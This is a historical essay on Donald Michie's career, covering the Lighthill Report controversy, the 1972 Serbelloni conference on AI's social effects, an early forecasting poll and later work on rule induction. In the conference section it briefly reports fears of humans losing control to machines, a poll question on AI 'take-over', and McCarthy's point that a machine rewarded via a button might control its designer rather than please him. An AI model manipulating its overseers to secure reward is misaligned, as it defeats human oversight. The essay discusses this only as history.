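Edinburgh asked the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of British university science, for a PDP-10, the American computer that most AI laboratories in the United States used. The SRC's chairman, Sir Brian Flowers (not the Tommy Flowers who built Colossus), wrote to James Lighthill in September 1971, and Lighthill agreed to review the whole field of AI. Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge. He finished his survey in July 1972 after what he described as two months of reading and discussion. The SRC published it, with several replies, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

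Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A, Advanced Automation, aimed to replace people in specific tasks such as reading print or assembling products. Category C used computers to study the central nervous system, including the psychology of vision and language. He considered both worthwhile, though disappointing so far. Category B, which stood for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots", lay between them. He used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program counted as one. He argued that category B work could be justified only by what it contributed to A and C.

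Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, a plan of five steps has 100,000 possible forms and a plan of ten steps has ten billion. Faster computers barely help, because ten times the speed allows only one more step. Lighthill observed that programs escaped the explosion only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. His example was DENDRAL, an American program that used a great deal of chemistry to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. Chess programs played like good English county club players, and he attributed even that mainly to the human skill built into their scoring of positions.

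From this he concluded that general methods, which were supposed to connect automation with the study of the brain, did not work. Research on robots with eyes and hands had gone worst. Distinguishing everyday objects against a plain background took a discouraging amount of computer time. Meanwhile, conventional engineering had produced an aircraft landing system whose makers had to convince the authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He predicted that over the next twenty-five years A and C would each move closer to their own fields of application, and AI as a single subject would break up.

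Lighthill also speculated that men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. He called the idea "highly uncertain", but including it did not help convince researchers that he had taken them seriously.

The observation about knowledge was the best part of the survey. It fits FREDDY, which could handle only parts that someone had shown it and assemblies that someone had programmed. But Lighthill was less convincing about how to classify work like FREDDY. He listed product assembly under category A and called factory assembly one of its most promising areas, citing a new £40 million Japanese programme. Tate recalls that the Post Office gave Popplestone a contract to study the use of FREDDY for moving and stacking parcels. By Lighthill's test of usefulness, the Edinburgh robot had a fair claim to be advanced automation. It is unclear from the survey whether he would have agreed,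 because he removed all specific comments on British research before publication.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, accepted the three categories but said that B should stand for "Basic" research. He argued that it sought the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, which was a scientific goal whether or not it helped A or C. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. Longuet-Higgins did too, which was more awkward for Michie because they were still colleagues at Edinburgh. He praised Lighthill's "shrewd and comprehensive critique" of AI as technology, including the doubts about robotics. He objected only that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. He thought the real value of AI was in making theories of the mind precise enough to run on a computer, and he proposed the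 name "cognitive science" for the subjects it would serve.

Michie answered that robots were equipment for testing a theory of intelligence that did not yet exist, just as wind tunnels are equipment for testing theories of flight. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds, he argued, is aerodynamics, and nobody would call it "Building Wind-tunnels". *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) had made the positive case, defining the goal as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found".

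The analogy refutes the idea that robot builders were merely making toys. It is less effective against the charge that they had little theory to test, and Michie admitted that the science was "at a primitive stage". He listed results on searching and learning, but asked that researchers be judged by whether they advanced programming. He spent much of the rest of his reply arguing for the purchase of the PDP-10, which he said British groups needed to run software from American laboratories.

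Michie also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, and named them in the survey only because he had read their work. The consultation list that Agar found in Lighthill's papers supports this, since the outside experts on it worked in Britain. Another complaint is harder to assess. In 1973 Michie asked whether Lighthill should not have "asked to see the experimental robotics work" when he visited Edinburgh. By 1990 he was writing that Lighthill had asked to see the robot, but did not want anyone to operate or explain it. Perhaps Michie did not count looking at a motionless machine as seeing the work, but the two versions give very different impressions of the visit.

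John McCarthy of Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, wrote the most searching reply. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), he argued that Lighthill's categories left out AI's central subject, the study of problem-solving processes independently of both applications and brains. Chess seems to require looking ahead, he wrote, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. If so, there can be general facts about problem solving for a science to discover. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and they usually called a device that reduces it a "heuristic". The landing system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, but a plane that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it would need AI.

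McCarthy did not think the field was healthy, though. He wrote that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He rated AI's progress as moderate and mentioned a £250 bet, which he later lost, that chess programs would improve enough by 1978.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London for its *Controversy* series, on Lighthill's claim that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. The University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* page lists the other speakers as Michie, Gregory and McCarthy, who had met the previous year at a conference in Italy on the social effects of their research. Gregory had left Edinburgh three years earlier, and his appearance with Michie suggests that falling out over how to run a department had not turned him against AI. By Michie's account, the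 SRC had already stopped supporting the robot FREDDY in February.

### What broke up the School

The founders of AI at Edinburgh had been quarrelling for years before the Lighthill report, which many accounts blame for the field's collapse there. Howe writes that they had disagreed over the aims of the research since the start of the collaboration. When Gregory resigned in 1970, the university replaced the department with a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee. Michie, Longuet-Higgins, Meltzer and Howe each ran a separate unit within it. Willshaw remembers that Longuet-Higgins was happy for Michie to have his big robot project but did not want to be involved. According to Howe, word of the discord reached the SRC, which responded by calling in Lighthill. Howe had taken over Gregory's group and later ran the department that replaced the School, so he knew the dispute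 at first hand but was not neutral.

Agar found from Lighthill's papers that the SRC had given Lighthill a preliminary steer on his apparently independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer". Agar traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems, so the steer does not mean he wrote to order. Lighthill had once delayed a major paper on aircraft noise for sixteen months to make it readable for engine designers.

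Agar also found in Michie's papers a study of British computing for 1964 in which Michie had drawn the field as a dumb-bell, with "Advanced Computer Science and Automation" (A) at one end, "Computer-based CNS Research" (C) at the other, and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. Agar concludes that, ironically, Lighthill must have taken his scheme from this drawing, directly or indirectly, and the similar wording makes this very likely. However, Michie had placed machine intelligence inside A, near the bridge, while Lighthill put much of it on the bridge, which he argued was not worth building.

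Michie maintained that the SRC already had a better basis for its decisions in a review its computing committee had published in June 1972, which recommended more support for machine intelligence. He complained that Lighthill's survey, commissioned privately by the chairman, had displaced this review. He contrasted the survey with the 1966 American review of machine translation, whose chairman was a research director at Bell Laboratories with expert knowledge of the field. In *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of the same 1990 exchange, Lam defended the choice of Lighthill as "in line with British practice" and better than most such appointments.

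Michie wrote that most of the researchers who lost their livelihoods in the funding cuts found places overseas, and Tate remembers five or six years with little investment in AI. Some funding continued, and Tate's own planning project won a follow-on grant, although he chose to take another job. The ambitious, general-purpose work that Lighthill had singled out suffered most.

Because the School had not reduced the tensions, the University Court appointed a committee under Norman Feather, which reported in 1974. It recommended keeping AI but replacing the School with a single department and giving Michie a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, adds that other departments, burdened with teaching, resented a group that had so much publicity and did mostly research. The new department soon began teaching undergraduates. The Lighthill report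 and the SRC's decisions largely explain why FREDDY lost its funding, but the quarrels better explain why Michie and his colleagues separated.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Unit

Meltzer became head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and Burstall worked there until 1979. The department's staff later developed Edinburgh Prolog, a logic programming language that influenced Japan's large computing programme of the 1980s. Michie ran the much smaller Machine Intelligence Research Unit. He turned to chess endgames, which could be studied without a camera, robot arm or workshop.

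In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The next month Lighthill wrote to the head of the research council to defend his report. He said it had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh by letting the university carry on with the main work "while Michie moved to the sidelines". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the department's record gives the claim some support.

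The Alvey Programme, a government scheme for research in information technology, brought new funding in 1983. Its officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and used "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead, which Michie attributed to Lighthill's lingering influence. The department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. Michie accepted the university's offer of early retirement in 1982 and gave up his chair in 1984.

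## Forecasts, social risks and the Turing Institute, 1972–2007

While defending FREDDY's funding, Michie also tried to get AI researchers to discuss how intelligent machines might affect society. In 1970 he approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a conference. After almost two years of letters, the foundation hosted one from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, its centre on Lake Como in Italy. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the event from the foundation's archive and Michie's papers.

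### The Serbelloni conference

Ten men took part officially. Besides Michie and McCarthy, they were Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, the computer scientists Peter Landin and John Alan Robinson, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh. Michie wanted Balfour, a director of the Bank of Scotland, as a "lay assessor". He also insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a full member. The villa's director counted her among the wives, and no record survives of anything she contributed.

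Michie had written little on the subject, so he relied on a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory. Gregory argued that the important effects of a technology often begin unnoticed. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where residents fell ill. He thought the hardest questions, such as whether a machine should act as a judge, were moral ones that no measurement could settle. Gregory did not go to Italy, although the University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* page places him there. The villa's director said afterwards that the group had badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

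Green wrote an outline of the topics. The group feared that people would lose freedom as machines took over decisions, and lose control because they could not understand complex systems. Networks running a city might disregard human values. Computers might serve "political megalomaniacs", or help a democracy become tyrannical through better methods of detection, persuasion and coercion. The group also foresaw "international cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence. Its members could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies".

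In his 1973 *Nature* article, Michie explained how the loss of control might happen. Cities would computerise their telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banks by ordinary means, then join the separate networks together. Later, engineers would add planning programs first developed for robots in space or under the sea. City dwellers could end up depending on systems that nobody fully understood, without anyone having decided to hand over control. Michie suggested auditing computer programs, developing programs to analyse other programs, and writing programs to teach people to use intelligent systems. He also listed benefits. Factories might recover the variety of handmade goods, and a hobbyist might build a house or publish a book at home.

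### The decision to wait

In a signed joint conclusion, the group acknowledged that computing already had important social consequences, but recommended no action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

McCarthy favoured waiting because he expected AI itself to show people the consequences of different policies far better than they could foresee them in 1972. He saw danger in a self-improving system whose improvements nobody understood. He pointed out that a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button might more easily control the designer than please him. But he considered existing attempts too primitive to do any harm.

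Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous". She argues that the participants were quite willing to forecast and that McCarthy's confidence in future machines was itself speculation. She also suspects that money played a part. In April 1971 Michie had described the planned meeting only in terms of threats, including unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image and military dangers. Lighthill then started his review, and Michie had good reason to show that his research was useful. Green's later outline gave benefits roughly as much space as threats.

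The timing fits, but Lighthill did not finish his report until the month after the conference, so Michie could only have been reacting to the prospect of a bad one. Powell says only that it might have influenced him. "Disingenuous" is also a harsh word for people who could name a danger without knowing how to prevent it. Her criticism is stronger for dangers they had some idea how to prevent. They could have recommended audits of the programs that banks and governments were already using in 1972.

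Michie wanted to take the subject further and asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that there was "rather little support" for it. He then tried to hold a second conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not get the money and participants together. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and some time before 1984 he proposed teaching it to Edinburgh undergraduates.

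As his colleagues lost interest, Michie looked for help outside the field. He invited the Labour politician Shirley Williams and an Oxford historian to Spetsai, and argued for collaboration between East and West. Powell thinks Michie's politics significantly shaped his work on social implications. Michie had left the Communist Party in the 1950s but remained a socialist, and he spent years as science correspondent of the *Daily Worker*. According to Davis's review *Donald Michie*, Michie regularly attended political congresses and demonstrations, and in 2003 he wrote a long critique of Britain's part in the Iraq war.

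Powell mostly documents whom Michie approached here, and gives less evidence of what he wanted governments to do. Michie's main correspondent on the subject was Balfour, a banker. Michie's socialism did not make him suspicious of technology. When Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attacked AI researchers in 1976 for ignoring the human effects of their work, Michie accused him of "demagogy" and wrote that science and technology were, on balance, forces for good.

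### The poll of 1972

Michie gave everyone at Serbelloni two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. He asked how soon machines would approach adult human intelligence and how soon there would be significant industrial spin-off, on a scale from five to fifty years. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would wither, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

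In *Nature*, Michie reported the answers of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated when machine intelligence would reach human level, when it would produce industrial spin-off, when it would contribute to the study of the brain, and when brain research would contribute to it. Most thought that success would enrich human culture. Of those who answered the question about a take-over, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Michie did not give exact figures.

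Michie published the respondents' forecasts only as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) put them in a table in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, and Muehlhauser (2016) used that table for the percentages in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Of the respondents, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent in more than fifty years.

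Michie wrote almost nothing about his method. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, says on its page *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether he ran the poll. He very likely did, because Powell found the questionnaire in the Rockefeller archive, its questions match, and she identifies the two surveys as the same. It is still unknown how he chose the sixty-seven respondents or how many others did not reply, and he does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that there appear to have been only five possible answers, so some people who meant thirty-five years may have chosen fifty.

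Even so, nothing else like it survives from the period. The next such survey listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) dates from 2005. Grace points out that the median answer, fifty years, was longer than in almost every later survey, where thirty to forty was typical. This contradicts the common belief that early AI researchers all expected quick success. The famous early predictions were public statements by a few prominent people, and she suggests that such statements tend to be more optimistic than researchers' survey answers.

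The fifty-year horizon ended in 2022, so about three in five respondents had expected human-level machines too soon. The largest survey that AI Impacts lists is from 2023. In it, 1,714 participants gave a date for an even chance of human-level AI, and the median was 2047, twenty-five years after the horizon ended.

Michie measured progress against a list of seven abilities that even a crude working model of intelligence should have, including making plans, recovering from mistakes and accepting new goals. The Apollo guidance computer had taken astronauts to the Moon and back, but it had only one of them, because its programmers had prepared it for every likely situation. Going to the tobacconist's would be harder for a machine, since someone might have blocked the stairs or locked the door. By 1973 each ability existed in some experimental program. He thought the least understood was inductive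 generalisation, drawing general rules from particular cases.

### Rules from examples

Michie's later research centred on rule induction, in which a program derives rules from examples of good decisions. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialist knowledge, were attracting commercial interest by the early 1980s. Their builders usually obtained the rules by interviewing specialists, which was slow because people often cannot explain how they make skilled decisions. Michie called this the "Feigenbaum bottleneck", after Edward Feigenbaum, one of the creators of DENDRAL, and used rule induction to get round it.

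Chess endgames suited this work because a computer can calculate the right answer for every position, so any rule can be checked conclusively. Michie set the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan a problem about king and rook against king and knight. The program had to determine, from the pattern on the board alone, whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of moves. Four different pieces can be placed on a chessboard in about 15 million ways, including illegal positions, which is too many for anyone to memorise.

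Valsala Narayanan traces Quinlan's ID3 method to this challenge. ID3 builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict. At each branch it picks the question that removes the most uncertainty. If a share *p* of the positions are lost, the uncertainty in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Suppose 8 of 16 positions are lost, which gives an uncertainty of 1 bit. One question divides them into two groups of eight, with seven lost positions in the first and one in the second. Each group has an uncertainty of 0.54 bits, so the question reduces the uncertainty by 0.46 bits. Another question puts four lost positions in each group and doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. ID3 uses the first question to split the positions, then splits each group in the same way until every group contains only lost or only safe positions.

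The resulting trees could be accurate and still useless to a chess player. Michie described ID3's rules as "massively unwieldy and incomprehensible". With his student Alen Shapiro he developed structured induction, in which a person first breaks the problem into smaller concepts and names them. The program learns a small tree for each concept from its own examples, and a tree at the top combines the answers. A tree built from six yes-or-no questions can have up to 64 endings. If those questions are split into two concepts of three each, the two small trees have at most 8 endings each and the top tree has at most 4, for a maximum of 20. But someone has to find a sensible way to divide the problem, just as the designer of BOXES had to choose the ranges.

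In his CV Michie claimed that he and his students had produced endgame knowledge that grandmasters lacked, and that their programs explained themselves better than human experts could. The first claim is easy to believe because a computer can check every position, but whether the second is true depends on who reads the explanations.

### Machines that teach

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) credits Michie as the first to recognise, in 1982, that people and machines may represent knowledge in incompatible ways. He assumed a "human window", a range of representations that people can follow. A table of 15 million chess positions falls outside it because nobody can memorise that much. A very short program can also fall outside it if running it takes millions of steps, too many for anyone to work through mentally.

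In 1988 Michie divided learning programs into three grades. A weak learner gets better at its task by learning from data. A strong learner can also state what it has learned in symbols that people understand. An ultra-strong learner can also teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better. MENACE was a weak learner, since its beads recorded good moves but gave no general advice about how to play. A huge ID3 tree is a doubtful case of strong learning, because its rules are explicit but people can't understand them.

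Researchers still use the ultra-strong grade, partly because they can test it. In such a test, one group of people studies only examples, another also gets the machine's explanation, and both then try new problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes ultra-strong learning as a central aim for AI systems that do research, so that people do not have to accept discoveries on authority. It credits the first successful demonstration to a team led by Stephen Muggleton, whom Michie had mentored.

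Muggleton also worked on a later trial with a less encouraging result, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught volunteers to find faults in electrical circuits. The best test is the one that divides the possible faults most evenly, by the same measure of uncertainty that ID3 uses. A program learned this strategy as logical rules, and language models turned the rules into explanations in plain English. Some volunteers studied alone, some had these explanations, and others had short ones written by an expert. They then chose the first test in fifteen problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

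Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made ones from earlier experiments, but the volunteers who read the machine-written ones did no better than those who had studied alone. The expert's short versions helped people who had started with higher scores. Ai and colleagues call the results exploratory, and the best language models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones they used and might teach better. Still, the gap between the judges' ratings and the volunteers' scores is a good argument for testing explanations on people, as Michie's definition requires.

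### The Turing Institute

Michie, Peter Mowforth and Tim Niblett formed the Turing Institute in June 1983, out of the Machine Intelligence Research Unit at Edinburgh, to combine AI research with work for industry. It moved to Glasgow with support from the Scottish Development Agency and worked closely with Strathclyde University. Accounts of its founding give dates from 1983 to 1985. Michie himself gave 1984, perhaps because the institute was only then becoming established in Glasgow. Balfour became chairman and Shirley Williams joined the board. Michie was director of research, and chief scientist from 1986.

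Companies including IBM, Shell, British Airways and Unilever sent staff to the Turing Institute to develop AI applications. In 1984, under a contract with the Radian Corporation, the institute used RuleMaster, a rule-induction program, to produce code for the Space Shuttle's auto-lander. The training examples came from a NASA simulator. A simulator can supply many examples without risking a spacecraft, but the resulting rules are only as reliable as the simulation.

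Michie made the largest commercial claim in his CV, where he wrote that a 1984 rule-based program for Westinghouse raised the yield of a uranium refining plant from less than 85 per cent to about 95 per cent and saved over $10 million a year. On those figures, the share of material lost fell by about two-thirds. Westinghouse later funded the institute's next robot project, Freddy 3, which suggests that the company was satisfied but does not confirm the savings.

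With Claude Sammut, Michie also used rule induction to make autopilots. Their program learned by imitating student pilots on a desktop flight simulator. This avoided the problem with interviews, because the pilots did not have to explain what they were doing.

Muggleton's group at the institute developed inductive logic programming, which learns rules expressed in formal logic, and applied it to protein folding and drug design. Other staff built an online manual for the international banking network SWIFT, with linked pages much like those of the later World Wide Web. In 1990 the institute held the first Robot Olympics. It also did military work, including target tracking for the Ministry of Defence, although in 1971 Michie had listed military dangers among the threats from machine intelligence.

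The institute was in financial difficulty from 1989 and closed in 1994. Members of Parliament raised the matter in the Commons, and the scientists and the development agency blamed each other. Mowforth, who was not neutral because he had co-founded the institute, complained that the authorities had withdrawn support while Scotland led the world.

### Last years

In 1995 Michie founded a charity, the Human-Computer Learning Foundation, and became its treasurer. His later research included conversational agents, programs that converse with people. The World Congress on Expert Systems awarded him its Feigenbaum Medal in 1996 for turning machine learning into an industrial tool, and in 2001 he received the Award for Research Excellence of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence. He had already shared the 1988 embryo-transfer award with McLaren. On 28 June 2007 he gave a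 talk on the early history of AI in Britain, which is available at his request on the University of Edinburgh's *Donald Michie Home Page*. He died in a car accident nine days later, on 7 July, aged 83.
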